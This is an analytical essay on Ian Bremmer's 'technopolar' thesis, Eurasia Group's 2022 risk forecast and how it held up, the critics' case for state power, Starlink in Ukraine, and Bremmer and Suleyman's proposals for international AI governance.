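# The "technopolar world": Eurasia Group's 2022 warning about technology companies as geopolitical actors

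## What the 2022 report argued

"Technopolar" is the American political scientist Ian Bremmer's word for a world order in which technology companies compete with states for geopolitical influence. He set out the idea in an essay in autumn 2021. In January 2022 Eurasia Group, the consultancy he founded, ranked a "technopolar world" second among the year's ten most important political risks.

### Eurasia Group and its list

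Eurasia Group sells advice on politics to investors and companies. Bremmer started it in New York in 1998 with a staff of one, according to Eurasia Group's *Our Story*, and at first it covered the states of the former Soviet Union. Its clients now include large corporations and financial institutions around the world. Each January the firm publishes *Top Risks*, a ranked forecast for the year ahead. Bremmer wrote the 2022 edition, Eurasia Group's *Top Risks 2022* (2022), with Cliff Kupchan, the firm's chairman, and it came out on 3 January. In the press release Eurasia Group (2022) named investors, companies and the public as its readers. The firm also vouched for the list's accuracy with an example: the 2021 edition had put America's divided politics first, two days before a crowd stormed the US Capitol. (That is one hit, and the firm that sells the forecasts picked it.)

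Bremmer presented the list on American public radio the day it appeared, in WBUR's *A new year, a new list of global political risks* (2022). Executives seem to have paid attention. Two days later, in Marketplace's *Forecasting the biggest challenges facing companies in 2022* (2022), he reported hearing from many chief executives about the ninth risk, the pressure on companies to take political sides. In March, Eurasia Group's *2022 Top Geopolitical Risks* (2022) reworked the list as a table for corporations in the Middle East. The technopolar world had one line in the table, with "Global operations" as its market impact, and no slide of its own. Much of the presentation covered Russia, which had been fifth on the January list and had since invaded Ukraine. These sources are evidence that businesses paid attention to the list as a whole, but they give little indication of how many executives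 worried about the technopolar world, its second item.

The word "technopolar" follows the pattern of "unipolar" and "bipolar". Scholars of international relations use "polarity" to describe how power is spread among states. The Cold War was bipolar, with the United States and the Soviet Union as its poles; the 1990s were unipolar, with the United States as the only pole; a multipolar system has three or more centres of power. These poles are all states, but Bremmer wants to count companies as well.

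States have had no rivals as geopolitical actors because they hold sovereignty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* gives the usual definition, "supreme authority within a territory". Authority here means a recognised right to command and be obeyed, not just the power to make people comply. It is supreme if nobody inside the borders ranks higher, and it covers people simply because they live there. A world divided among such states is often called Westphalian, after the Peace of Westphalia, the treaties that ended the Thirty Years War in 1648. Bremmer and Kupchan date the order of nation-states from those treaties. Some scholars reject the date because the treaties do not prescribe a system of sovereign states and important parts of statehood were much older.

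The technopolar argument depends much more on how sovereignty is defined than on what happened in 1648. A company has no territory, and its users owe it obedience only under its terms of service. Eurasia Group's one-page definition, *Technopolarity* (2023), therefore bases sovereignty on control over data, algorithms and servers instead of physical territory and military might. Bremmer's critics mainly dispute whether this still counts as sovereignty.

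"G-Zero" is Bremmer's name for a world in which no country or group of countries is able and willing to lead. Eurasia Group has used the term for more than a decade, and it was still the top risk in the firm's *The G-Zero wins* (2025). In the 2022 overview, Bremmer and Kupchan described the United States and China as absorbed in trouble at home. They wrote that smaller countries, corporations, local governments and civil society were filling some of the leadership gap, and that "quasi-sovereign technology firms" were doing so in digital space, meaning the online services, platforms, code and data through which people communicate, trade and work.

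### The essay behind it

Bremmer published "The Technopolar Moment" in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2021. In a video that month, *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order*, Bremmer (2021) explained that the title refers to the big technology companies being geopolitical actors themselves, and that anyone trying to foresee the balance of power has to study them alongside the United States, Europe and China. He had never thought this of oil companies or banks. He wrote in the essay, as quoted in The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?*, that the companies "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space and that they "face constraints on their power to act".

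Bremmer's main example is the aftermath of 6 January 2021, when supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the Capitol. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, his own summary of the essay, he contrasted the companies' response with the government's. Facebook and Twitter swiftly removed Trump from their platforms. The payment companies PayPal and Stripe and the online-shop provider Shopify also acted against him. Amazon, Apple and Google banished Parler, a social network that rioters had used to organise. Congress and the courts, in Bremmer's account, were powerless, and the police acted late and relied on social media to identify offenders. He did not call the companies' decisions irresponsible, but he was struck that they had acted by choice and alone, under rules nobody had voted for, and he called that an exercise of sovereignty.

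The contrast is somewhat exaggerated. The House of Representatives impeached Trump a week after the riot, and he remained commander-in-chief until 20 January, even after losing his Twitter account. But within days the companies cut a sitting president off from most of his online audience, which no branch of government had done or tried to do.

Bremmer's second example, from national security, is the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers broke into US government agencies and private companies. He credited Microsoft, not the National Security Agency or US Cyber Command, with first finding the intruders and shutting them out. The security company FireEye has the better claim to the discovery, but it was also a private firm, so his point still holds.

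Bremmer acknowledged that powerful companies are nothing new, citing the East India Company, Exxon and the German chemical group IG Farben. But he argued that they worked in physical space and through governments, which stayed at least nominally in charge even where a company had captured their policy. The East India Company fits this argument less easily because it ruled much of India with its own army, though it did so under a royal charter, and the British Crown took over its territories in 1858. In passages reprinted in Democracy Digest's *A ‘Technopolar Moment’?*, Bremmer claimed that technology companies have two advantages their predecessors lacked. First, they created the space in which they hold power, and governments cannot fully control it. Politicians in many democracies, for example, now need a following on Facebook or Twitter to raise money and win votes. Second, they supply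 a growing share of everything a modern society runs on, online and off. Alibaba and Tencent dominate payments, social media, video streaming, e-commerce and logistics in China.

If companies are actors of this kind, it matters what they want, and Bremmer complained that political scientists, who have plenty of terms for governments, had none for them. He proposed three:

- A *globalist* company wants open world markets and wants governments to leave it alone. Apple is his example.
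- A *national champion* serves its home state and treats the government as a partner, much as the arms maker Lockheed did in the twentieth century. Here he named Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment.
- A *techno-utopian* company has a founder who expects technology to replace much of what states do. Bremmer pointed to Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no central operator). Buterin, as Bremmer described him, expects cryptocurrency to displace state money.

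These categories describe tendencies, and the sorting is loose. In the video, Bremmer placed Google a little towards the national champions. Four days later, the Star Tribune column *Big Tech is a growing geopolitical force* (2021), based partly on his press call, grouped Google with Apple and Facebook as globalists. The column also included an early objection from Craig Kafura of the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, who wrote that a company operating across borders becomes beholden to several governments at once rather than escaping its obligations to them.

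Bremmer had already conceded part of this. He wrote that corporations exist only because states' laws create them, and that their servers, money and staff are all in some state's territory, which gives states power over them. He called the companies' rise to some extent a policy choice and thought it too soon to conclude that the nation-state was finished. He also described how the future would differ depending on which type of company prevailed.

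By the end of 2021, Bremmer was making the claim more firmly. GZERO Media, a news company that Eurasia Group owns, summarised one of his speeches in *State of the World with Ian Bremmer*. According to the summary, he argued that technology companies have "final authority" in the digital world, just as governments make the laws of the physical one. He asked sceptics whether the president of the United States or the head of Meta, Facebook's parent company, would do more to influence the 2022 congressional elections, and he thought the answer was not obvious.

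### The argument of the 2022 risk

Eurasia Group's *Technopolar world* (2022), the chapter on the report's second risk, is under a thousand words long. It opens by predicting that hackers will get hold of personal data, algorithms trained on biased data will make destructive decisions, online mobs will incite violence and set off runs on stocks, and tens of millions of people will fall for conspiracy theories. Bremmer and Kupchan traced all of these problems to digital space, where a handful of companies make and enforce the rules.

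The 2022 report argued that technology companies design and run digital space and write its code, including the algorithms that select what people see and hear. These choices affect people's economic and social opportunities and, in the end, their opinions. A government that wants to alter any of this has to change a system that the companies built and can rebuild.

Key parts of daily life and some essential functions of the state already depended on digital space. Bremmer and Kupchan expected people to spend even more time online in 2022, much of it in the "metaverse", a more immersive version of the web then in development. They expected its economy to come to depend on blockchain platforms. As more activity moves online, the companies' power grows even if they do nothing to seek it.

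Bremmer and Kupchan expected governments to respond, but only to "fiddle at the margins". They predicted many headlines about governments controlling the companies, but dismissed the measures behind them as "rear-guard actions". They argued that none of the new rules would soon threaten the companies' profits, and that the companies would keep investing those profits in digital space and so remain its main builders and enforcers. On this view, a fine or a ban on a business practice matters only if it slows that investment. Decentralised platforms posed a separate difficulty because financial regulators had designed their tools for banks and other intermediaries, and a blockchain may have none.

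The 2022 report goes further than Bremmer's October essay, which left open whether states would use their levers. In January he and Kupchan wrote that "States will fail to halt this trend." Their colleagues were less definite. GZERO Media's *Top Risks 2022* (2022) describes the same risk as an intensifying conflict over who will set the rules. In GZERO Media's *The technopolar world*, Kevin Allison, who directed Eurasia Group's work on technology and geopolitics, likewise described governments and companies competing over who will ultimately control cyberspace. Continued lobbying and lawsuits would fit a contest that is still going on, but the claim that companies already hold sovereignty would require evidence that they prevail when a determined government opposes them.

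Bremmer and Kupchan thought technology companies governed digital space badly, which made their control of it a risk as well as a change in world politics. They compared the technology giants to developing countries whose institutions have not caught up with their power. Such a country may grow fast and still lack the expertise to educate its citizens or keep them safe. The comparison fits the companies' lack of capacity, since a platform can gain a billion users much faster than it can learn to moderate what they post in all their languages. It fits less well with the claim that the companies have no interest in governing and no business model for it. A poor country's government usually wants better schools but lacks the means. On this account, the companies had the means but little reason to spend them on governing, so growing richer would not solve the problem.

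According to the report, developing countries face a harder choice than rich ones. They need the technology companies' digital services to take part in the modern economy, but those services bring poor cybersecurity and viral disinformation.

China looks like a counterexample, since it has the world's most sophisticated internet firewall and surveillance system, and its leader, Xi Jinping, had readily cracked down on companies he thought too big. Bremmer and Kupchan answered that the Communist Party needs strong economic growth to keep its legitimacy. They argued that if Xi pressed too hard on Alibaba and its founder Jack Ma, China would not get the digital infrastructure it needs to raise productivity and living standards over the long run. Beijing sees these companies as possible threats, but its economy also depends on them, and Bremmer and Kupchan thought every country faces some version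 of this dilemma. This claim is weaker than the one about sovereignty, because China could still control the companies even if doing so hurt its economy. Bremmer had said in October that China no longer had a techno-utopian like Ma, because its leaders did not want one.

Finally, Bremmer and Kupchan predicted harm to society and business. Disinformation would weaken Americans' faith in their democracy. Because companies and governments would fail to agree on data privacy, cybersecurity and the safe use of artificial intelligence, the United States and China would quarrel more over all three, and the United States and Europe would not find common ground. Bremmer and Kupchan expected the digital world to split into separate parts as a result, and the supply of semiconductors to be disrupted further. They did not explain the link to semiconductors, which is not obvious, since chip shortages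 can have causes unrelated to internet governance, such as a pandemic or a factory fire.

### The forecasts

Most of what Bremmer and Kupchan predicted about governments names an actor and can be checked against the events of 2022. Their predictions about the companies and the harm give a direction without a measure, and the central one, on profits and influence, runs to no date more exact than "anytime soon". In the order of the argument, Eurasia Group forecast that:

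- people would spend more time in digital space in 2022, much of it in the metaverse, which would rely increasingly on blockchain-based economic systems that governments would struggle to rein in;
- the European Union would pass new laws in 2022 curbing some of the big technology companies' business practices;
- US regulators would advance their antitrust cases and begin the long process of writing new rules on digital privacy;
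- China would keep pressing its technology companies to follow national priorities;
- India and other countries would restrict the kinds of data that can leave their borders;
- none of these measures would soon make a serious dent in the largest companies' profits or influence, or limit their ability to invest in digital space;
- disinformation would get worse ahead of the US midterm elections in November 2022;
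- tension between the United States and China over data privacy, artificial intelligence and cybersecurity would rise, and efforts by the United States and Europe to agree on them would fall short;
- digital fragmentation would accelerate, and disruption to important technology supply chains, such as those for semiconductors, would intensify.

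## How the forecasts turned out, and whether states keep the last word

In January 2022, Eurasia Group predicted fairly well what governments would do. They took most of the measures it expected, and these did the companies little harm. Its forecasts about the metaverse and blockchain were poor. It also foresaw semiconductor supply problems, but not that the US government would deliberately cause many of them.

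### Laws, fines and lawsuits

The European Union passed two big laws in 2022, as forecast. The Digital Markets Act came into force on 1 November and forbids the largest platforms certain practices, such as ranking their own services above a rival's. The Digital Services Act followed on 16 November and obliges platforms to assess and reduce risks such as the sale of illegal goods. The European Commission, the EU's executive, took much longer to impose fines. These are the main ones so far:

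| Date | Company | Law | Fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Apple | Digital Markets Act | €500 million |
| April 2025 | Meta | Digital Markets Act | €200 million |
| December 2025 | X | Digital Services Act | €120 million |
| 2026 | Temu | Digital Services Act | €200 million |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | Digital Services Act | €550 million |
| July 2026 | Google | Digital Markets Act | €890 million |

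The largest of these fines, €890 million, was against Google for favouring its own services in search results and restricting developers in its Play Store (Stanciuc, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*, 2026). The European Commission went ahead even though Washington was threatening new tariffs (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026). It also fined AliExpress, a Chinese shopping site, for failing to stop sales of counterfeit and unsafe products (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026). At US$630 million, that fine is the largest yet under the Digital Services Act (South China Morning Post, *EU fines AliExpress US$630 million over illegal products*, 2026). More fines may follow, as the Commission's round-up of November's digital news (2026) included a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the same law.

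These are small sums for such companies. The Google fine is about $1 billion, less than four days' earnings for its parent, Alphabet, which made a net profit of about $100 billion in 2024. But fines are a poor measure of the laws' effects. Since March 2024 Apple has let iPhone owners in the EU install apps from rival stores, which it had always refused to allow. In October 2026 the Commission accepted a compliance plan from Temu, another Chinese shopping site, as Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reported. The plan requires Temu to examine whether its recommendation system spreads illegal goods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Google complained to Rao (2026), in *Google is facing a $1 billion fine*, that the search changes it made to comply had reduced travel bookings. Bremmer and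 Kupchan were right that the laws would not hurt profits, but they underestimated how far the laws would regulate rankings, recommendations and app stores, which they had treated as the companies' alone to control.

American regulators also advanced their antitrust cases, with mixed results. In January 2022 Judge James Boasberg let the Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta proceed, but in November 2025 he ruled that Meta holds no monopoly, and the commission appealed. The Justice Department beat Google twice, over search in August 2024 and over advertising technology in April 2025. The judge in the search case banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. Both sides appealed. The government sued Amazon in 2023 and Apple in 2024. The Federal Trade Commission began writing privacy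 rules in August 2022, but the effort produced no general privacy rule.

China kept up its pressure on technology companies, fining the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion in July 2022. India did nearly the opposite of what Eurasia Group expected. It withdrew a bill that would have kept some data inside the country, and its 2023 law allows transfers abroad unless the government forbids a particular destination. The forecast also covered "elsewhere", and that part holds because China began requiring security reviews for large exports of data in September 2022.

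### Chips, virtual worlds and the midterms

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and equipment for making them. This fits the forecast of worse disruption in semiconductors, but not the reasoning behind it. The US government decided to deny China a technology and told American companies to give up the sales, whereas Bremmer and Kupchan had expected disruption because companies and governments would fail to agree on how to govern digital space. The general chip shortage eased that year.

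On the same day, President Biden signed an order limiting how American intelligence agencies may use Europeans' data. The order led to a new EU–US agreement on data transfers in July 2023, so the two sides did find common ground on privacy. The internet did fragment further in 2022, but mainly because of Russia's war in Ukraine. Russia blocked Facebook and Instagram in March, and the EU banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik.

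The metaverse did not attract a mass audience. Horizon Worlds, Meta's main virtual world, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users in autumn 2022, according to internal documents obtained by the *Wall Street Journal*. Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes virtual worlds, headsets and smart glasses, lost $13.7 billion that year and about $67 billion from 2022 through 2025. Even the forecast that people would spend more time online, which had looked safe, seems to have been wrong. The research site DataReportal estimated that people's average daily time online was almost 5% lower in late 2022 than a year before, presumably because pandemic restrictions had ended.

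Cryptocurrency prices collapsed in 2022. The TerraUSD coin failed in May, the exchange FTX went bankrupt in November, and bitcoin lost nearly two-thirds of its value over the year. FTX was a company with a founder, so prosecutors could use ordinary criminal law, and a New York jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where money came from, was harder to regulate. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury had overstepped because nobody owns or controls the program's unchangeable code. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025. Bremmer and Kupchan therefore had a point about why regulators would struggle with decentralised systems, although the blockchain-based metaverse economy they expected did not appear.

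Eurasia Group was right in its central forecast that regulation would not soon dent the companies' profits. Meta's net income fell by about 41% in 2022, but regulators were not the main cause. Advertising was weak, Reality Labs was expensive, and Meta estimated that a privacy setting Apple had added to iPhones was costing it about $10 billion in revenue that year. By 2024 the six largest American technology companies were making about $500 billion a year in combined profit on revenue of nearly $2 trillion, according to the Columbia law professor Anu Bradford (2026) in *Comment la technologie redessine l’ordre mondial*.

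Eurasia Group gave no measure of disinformation, so it is hard to say whether it got worse before the 2022 midterms. American intelligence agencies detected more foreign influence activity than in the 2018 midterms, though no foreign leader seems to have ordered a campaign on the scale of those in presidential years. The damage to democracy was smaller than feared. Voters in Arizona, Michigan and Nevada rejected candidates for chief election official who denied the 2020 election result.

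GZERO Media's *A look back at “Top Risks 2022”* reviewed the whole list at the end of the year. The review was hardly independent, since GZERO belongs to Eurasia Group and the reviewer disclosed that he had contributed to the reports for 18 years. He acknowledged that the biggest mistake was failing to expect a full invasion of Ukraine, and he thought Bremmer and Kupchan were too pessimistic about voters' willingness to reject election deniers. But he gave no verdict on the technopolar world. He only described it as a warning that information technologies would disrupt people's lives and that the big companies would do little to help, which is much easier to get right than the forecast that "States will fail to halt this trend."

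### The case for the state

Stephen Walt, a Harvard international relations scholar, had attacked that claim before Eurasia Group made it. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) reprints the core of his article, which appeared in *Foreign Policy* in November 2021. Walt argued that companies owe their position to governments, which granted them limited liability, legal personhood and, in the United States, protection from lawsuits over what users post. Governments can also cut a company off from its suppliers, as Washington did when it blocked chip sales to Huawei. States also control the legitimate use of force and decide when and whom to fight. Walt added that people turn to the government in an emergency, not to technology executives such as Tim Cook.

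The cut-off in the Huawei example was not final. In 2023 the company returned with a phone built around an advanced Chinese-made chip. But it had heavy support from Beijing, so its return hardly suggests that companies can do without states. Joel Mathis had made a similar point in The Week, writing that governments can break up technology companies but so far not the reverse.

Daniel Drezner of Tufts University rejected the idea of a technopolar world in *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing*, written in late 2022, just after Elon Musk bought Twitter. He cited reporting that the Chinese government would have let TikTok die before it let an American buyer have its algorithm. He also noted that the chip controls went ahead even though they hurt globalist companies such as Apple and Intel. Musk, he argued, needed Saudi money for Twitter, Beijing's goodwill and the EU's permission to operate. Drezner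 answered the Marxist claim that the state depends on capital by arguing that capital also depends on the state.

TikTok's later history supports Drezner. Congress passed a law in 2024 that required the app's Chinese parent to sell it or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. A mostly American-owned joint venture took over the US business in January 2026, after the American and Chinese governments agreed. Drezner's view that Musk had little choice but to get on with Brussels looks weaker. Musk took Twitter out of the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in 2023, and two years later the Commission fined the company, by then called X.

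Bremmer conceded in 2021 that corporations depend on states' laws and that the nation-state was not finished, but added that states differ in how able and willing they are to use their powers. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, published in May 2025, he reviewed the European laws and the American lawsuits and wrote that none of them "changed who writes the rules of the digital world". The 2022 report had argued that Beijing could not press its companies too hard without hurting itself. In his new *Foreign Affairs* essay, reprinted in TEW List's *The Clash of Governments and Big Tech*, Bremmer conceded that the Communist Party had reasserted total control, and wrote that China might lose some long-term innovation as a result. His thesis therefore no longer covers one of the world's two largest digital economies.

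### Influence, rules and final authority

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three different claims as one: that companies influence events, that they make the rules inside their own services, and that they hold final authority over digital space. Bremmer has made all three. In the passages of his 2021 essay that Democracy Digest reprinted, he attributed "primary influence" in digital space to the companies. Eurasia Group wrote in its 2023 definition that they set rules in virtual space much as governments do over territory. In a December 2021 speech, as summarised in GZERO Media's *The next great game* (2021), Bremmer attributed "final authority" to them.

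Hardly anyone disputes that technology companies influence world politics. Drezner explicitly accepted that they have some independent effect. But oil companies and banks have had such an effect too, and Bremmer never thought they required a new term like "technopolar".

The evidence that technology companies make rules is stronger than critics tend to admit. Apple cost Meta billions by changing a privacy setting, without any legislature voting on the change. Walt's argument doesn't disprove this power, because a company can owe its legal existence to a state and still decide what a billion people see. Governments can override that power, though, as the EU did with Apple's app store. Bremmer's claim that nothing had changed was too strong by 2025. Companies still write most of the rules, but in Europe they now write some of them as regulators require.

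To show that companies hold final authority, Bremmer would need cases where a company defeated a determined government. In the clearest conflicts (Beijing against Alibaba, Washington against the chipmakers, both governments over TikTok), the companies lost. The best evidence on his side is that companies can withdraw services. In August 2023, Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid paying publishers under a new law. Meta had real leverage, since it could obey the law and still defeat much of its purpose. But the law stood, and Meta gave up part of its service in Canada.

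### Starlink in Ukraine

The critics' view is hardest to defend on war, the field that Walt most clearly reserved for states. As Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine's digital minister asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Musk's company SpaceX. SpaceX switched the service on within hours, and the first terminals arrived two days later. Ukraine's army came to depend on them for communications and for flying drones.

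Bremmer wrote in 2025 that SpaceX did this at no cost to Ukraine, but he didn't mention that others had helped pay. According to SpaceX's own figures, which CNN published in October 2022, governments and other donors had fully or partly paid for about 85% of the roughly 20,000 terminals and covered about 30% of the cost of the connection service. SpaceX had asked the Pentagon to take over the costs, which the company expected to approach $400 million over the next year. Musk dropped the request after CNN's story came out.

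The most famous episode came that autumn, when Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk said that he had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast while the drones were on their way. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to extend it because he feared a major escalation. Isaacson accepted the correction within days. The earlier version still appears in scholarly work, including Bradford's article, while Bremmer's 2025 account says Musk refused the request. Bremmer added that the Pentagon pleaded with Musk on Ukraine's behalf, without success. He may have merged two events, since the *New Yorker* reported that the Pentagon called Musk that October over outages at the front and the unpaid bill.

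The correction leaves open whether Musk ever cut off Starlink service in Ukraine. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that he had ordered coverage cut during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the Kherson region in late September 2022, and that at least a hundred terminals lost service. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

The legal background to Musk's refusal over Crimea helps the critics' case. He later said that American sanctions barred SpaceX from offering service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed a direct order from the president to switch it on. He gave this account a year afterwards, and it was never tested because no such order came. If it is true, Washington had the final say but did not use it. Ukraine had no law, licence or contract with which to compel SpaceX, so it had to accept Musk's decision that night.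 Walt and Drezner are right about states that have jurisdiction over a company, but their argument does not cover Ukraine's position in this case.

At the time, the Pentagon had no contract to enforce. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) quotes a senior official who recalled, "It wasn't like we could hold him in breach of contract". In June 2023 the Pentagon announced that it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink in Ukraine. It kept the terms secret, but according to Isaacson the military worked out the conditions of service, and SpaceX also began to sell a military version, Starshield, whose use the government controls. SpaceX was now obliged to provide what had been a favour, but its obligation was to Washington, which gave Ukraine a new worry. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink unless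 Ukraine signed a deal on its minerals. Musk denied it. *Oligarchic sovereignty* attributes the threat to Musk, but in Reuters' account it came from government officials, who were using the company's service to put pressure on Ukraine.

SpaceX still decides a lot. In February 2026, it worked with Ukraine to block the many terminals that Russian forces had been using without permission.

### Owners, tools and the will to use them

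Recent scholars have moved from asking whether companies are like states to studying the individuals who own them, as in the six essays of *Oligarchic sovereignty*, a forum in the *Review of International Studies*. Maha Rafi Atal points out that many technology companies have two classes of shares, a legal structure that lets a founder keep control after selling most of the stock. The founder can then pursue political aims at the expense of profit, and other shareholders cannot stop him. This explains the Starlink case better than "technopolar" does, because Musk personally made the decision.

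The contributors disagree about how independent such owners are. Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler argue that rivalry with China has drawn American technology companies into their government's strategy, so that they now depend on it for contracts and protection. Alina Utrata argues that people who run the computer systems a state depends on have a newer kind of power than lobbyists, because they can turn a system off without having to persuade an official. Amazon's cloud business claimed in 2020 to serve more than 6,000 government agencies. Erin Lockwood is concerned about accountability, since nobody can vote an owner out. She also notes that Cameroon, Namibia and South Africa all restricted Starlink in 2024, so smaller states use their powers too.

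Drezner wrote the last essay, and his tone had changed. In 2022 he had called it "bonkers" to think of technology companies as states with fewer and fewer checks on their power. Now he suggested that Atal might have understated how far the companies' owners encroach on sovereignty, because the owners also claim to be the only people planning for humanity's distant future. He kept his main objection, that corporate power does not last. None of the ten most valuable companies of 1980, and only one of those of 2000, was still in the top ten in 2025, but all ten of the largest economies of 2000 were. The comparison is a little unfair, because share prices move much faster than national output. It also shows only that particular companies fade, and governments would face the same difficulty if similar companies replaced them.

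Lucía Bosoer, focusing on the state, reaches a similar middle position in *Between retreat and return*. She grants that the companies have great structural power, the power to shape the conditions in which others must act, but she sees no clear sign that the state is retreating. She thinks the companies' power is a main reason why so many governments now demand control over their own digital infrastructure.

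Bradford makes the fullest recent case for what governments can still do. They can block mergers, tax digital services and ban AI systems from their markets, and a company that dislikes the rules must comply or leave. Her example is OpenAI. Its head, Sam Altman, suggested that the company might leave the EU because of its AI rules, then withdrew the threat within days. (She dates this to early 2026, but the well-known episode was in May 2023.) She concludes that OpenAI's sovereignty amounts to the freedom to stay out of a market.

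She is less confident that governments will use these powers. American companies have persuaded Congress that regulation would help China win the technology race, and the EU has begun to loosen its own AI rules to promote growth. Canada also dropped its digital tax in June 2025, just before the first payments fell due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. The companies benefited, but the pressure that made Canada yield came from another state. In a March 2026 interview for Capgemini Research Institute's *Navigating Tech Sovereignty in a Fractured World* (2026), Bradford said that Europe's regulatory leadership had passed its peak. Four months later, the Commission fined AliExpress and Google under laws that Europe had passed in 2022.

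## Bremmer's proposals for governing AI

In August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Bremmer extended the technopolar idea to artificial intelligence in a *Foreign Affairs* essay with Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind who was then running another AI company, Inflection AI. They explained why governments were losing control of AI and proposed international institutions in which governments and companies would manage it together.

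### Why AI is hard to govern

Bremmer and Suleyman's *The AI power paradox* (2023) argues that AI creates policy problems and, by developing so fast, makes them steadily harder to solve. Outside China, they wrote, a handful of companies decide what AI models can do and who may use them, how and where. These companies guard their methods so closely that nobody else fully understands what they are building. Bremmer and Suleyman called this control sovereignty, a disputed term Bremmer had already applied to digital space, and they expected AI to extend the companies' power far beyond the digital world.

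AI models also spread easily. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but running a finished one takes much less, and copying it costs almost nothing. Meta released Llama in early 2023 for approved researchers only, but the model leaked onto the internet within days. Bremmer and Suleyman expected free models to match the leading ones after two or three years. By late 2026 the best open models were Chinese and only months behind the leading ones.

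This second step is in tension with the first. If a few companies stay in control, governments know whom to regulate or invite to a negotiation, but if powerful models spread everywhere, those companies lose control too. Bremmer and Suleyman considered both futures and concluded that "either way" AI would develop outside government. That may be true, but including the companies in negotiations helps much less if the models spread.

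Bremmer thought rivalry between the United States and China ruled out a pause in AI development. In his view, each government fears the other's lead in AI more than any danger the technology might pose to its own society, so both see a pause as unilateral disarmament. This would make them unwilling, rather than unable, to stop.

Finally, rules arrive too late. The European Union took a decade or more to regulate earlier digital technologies, and its AI Act, then still a draft, would apply in full only from 2026. (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of the act's main rules by more than a year.) Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown tenfold every year for ten years. The research group Epoch AI later estimated growth of four to five times a year. Even at that rate, training compute would grow by a factor of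 hundreds during a four-year legislative process.

### Technoprudentialism

Bremmer and Suleyman called their answer "technoprudentialism", after the macroprudential regulation of banks. Ordinary bank supervisors ask whether a particular bank is sound, while macroprudential ones ask whether trouble in one place could bring down the whole financial system. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted institutions that would look for AI's risks to world stability in the same way, without choking off innovation. They set out five principles:

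- *Precautionary:* regulators should prevent harm before it happens, because some of it may be irreversible, and developers should have to show that their systems are reasonably safe.
- *Agile:* the rules should change as the technology does.
- *Inclusive:* everyone whose cooperation regulators need should take part, including the companies.
- *Impermeable:* the rules should cover every country and every stage of production, from chips to end use. Joining should be easy and leaving costly.
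- *Targeted:* different risks need different tools, from voluntary guidance to strict enforcement, and regulators need direct access to important models to choose well.

Impermeability is the hardest of these to achieve. Nearly every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet four countries outside it have nuclear weapons, even though these are much harder to copy than software.

The principles would guide at least three new international regimes. The first would establish facts, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. Suleyman wanted it to do more than the IPCC, which does no research of its own. In PBS's *Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman on the Race to Regulate AI* (2023), he described a panel that would have access to all the largest laboratories, test their models, examine their training data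 and tell competitors about any weaknesses it found.

The second regime would restrain the race between the United States and China. It would apply monitoring and verification methods from arms control to advanced chips and data centres. A third party would propose and police the limits. Inspectors can count chips, as they once counted missiles, but not copies of a program.

Bremmer and Suleyman proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board to respond to AI crises. They modeled it on the Financial Stability Board, in which central banks, finance ministries and regulators look for weaknesses in the world's financial system and coordinate their responses. The new board would pool expertise and deal directly with the largest technology companies. Bremmer told PBS that it would resemble the response to the 2008 financial crisis more than the United Nations. It would be a much stronger institution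 than the Financial Stability Board, which cannot give legally binding orders, even to its members. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted their board to have "clear authority" to remove a dangerous AI model from the internet.

### A dangerous open model

To see how the regimes would fit together, suppose a company plans to publish a model that can guide an untrained person through making a deadly virus. Under the precautionary principle, the company would first have to show that the model is safe. Testers from the scientific panel would find the dangerous ability and warn other developers. But the panel only advises, so a national regulator would have to stop the release.

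If the company had trained the model in secret, chip monitoring might have revealed it, because a large training run needs thousands of advanced chips in one or a few places. Monitoring would work poorly against a small model, or against someone who took a harmless open model and trained it further on biology.

If the company published the model anyway, the stability board would take it down or direct national authorities to do so. A site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, could delete its copy in minutes, but people who had already downloaded the model could keep it and pass it on. Meta had some copies of Llama removed in 2023, but others kept circulating. Bremmer and Suleyman suggested that Washington and Beijing might cooperate on "interventionist cybertools", presumably to break into computers holding such a model. They didn't explain what would happen if the computer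 was in a country that objected.

The developer's own government might also object, perhaps because it saw the model as a national asset. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that states should always keep a final veto, but did not say whether one state could use it alone. If so, a single government could break the impermeable system; otherwise, the board would have to overrule a state, possibly the United States or China. The design is therefore strongest before a release, and even then it depends heavily on national regulators.

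### A seat for the companies

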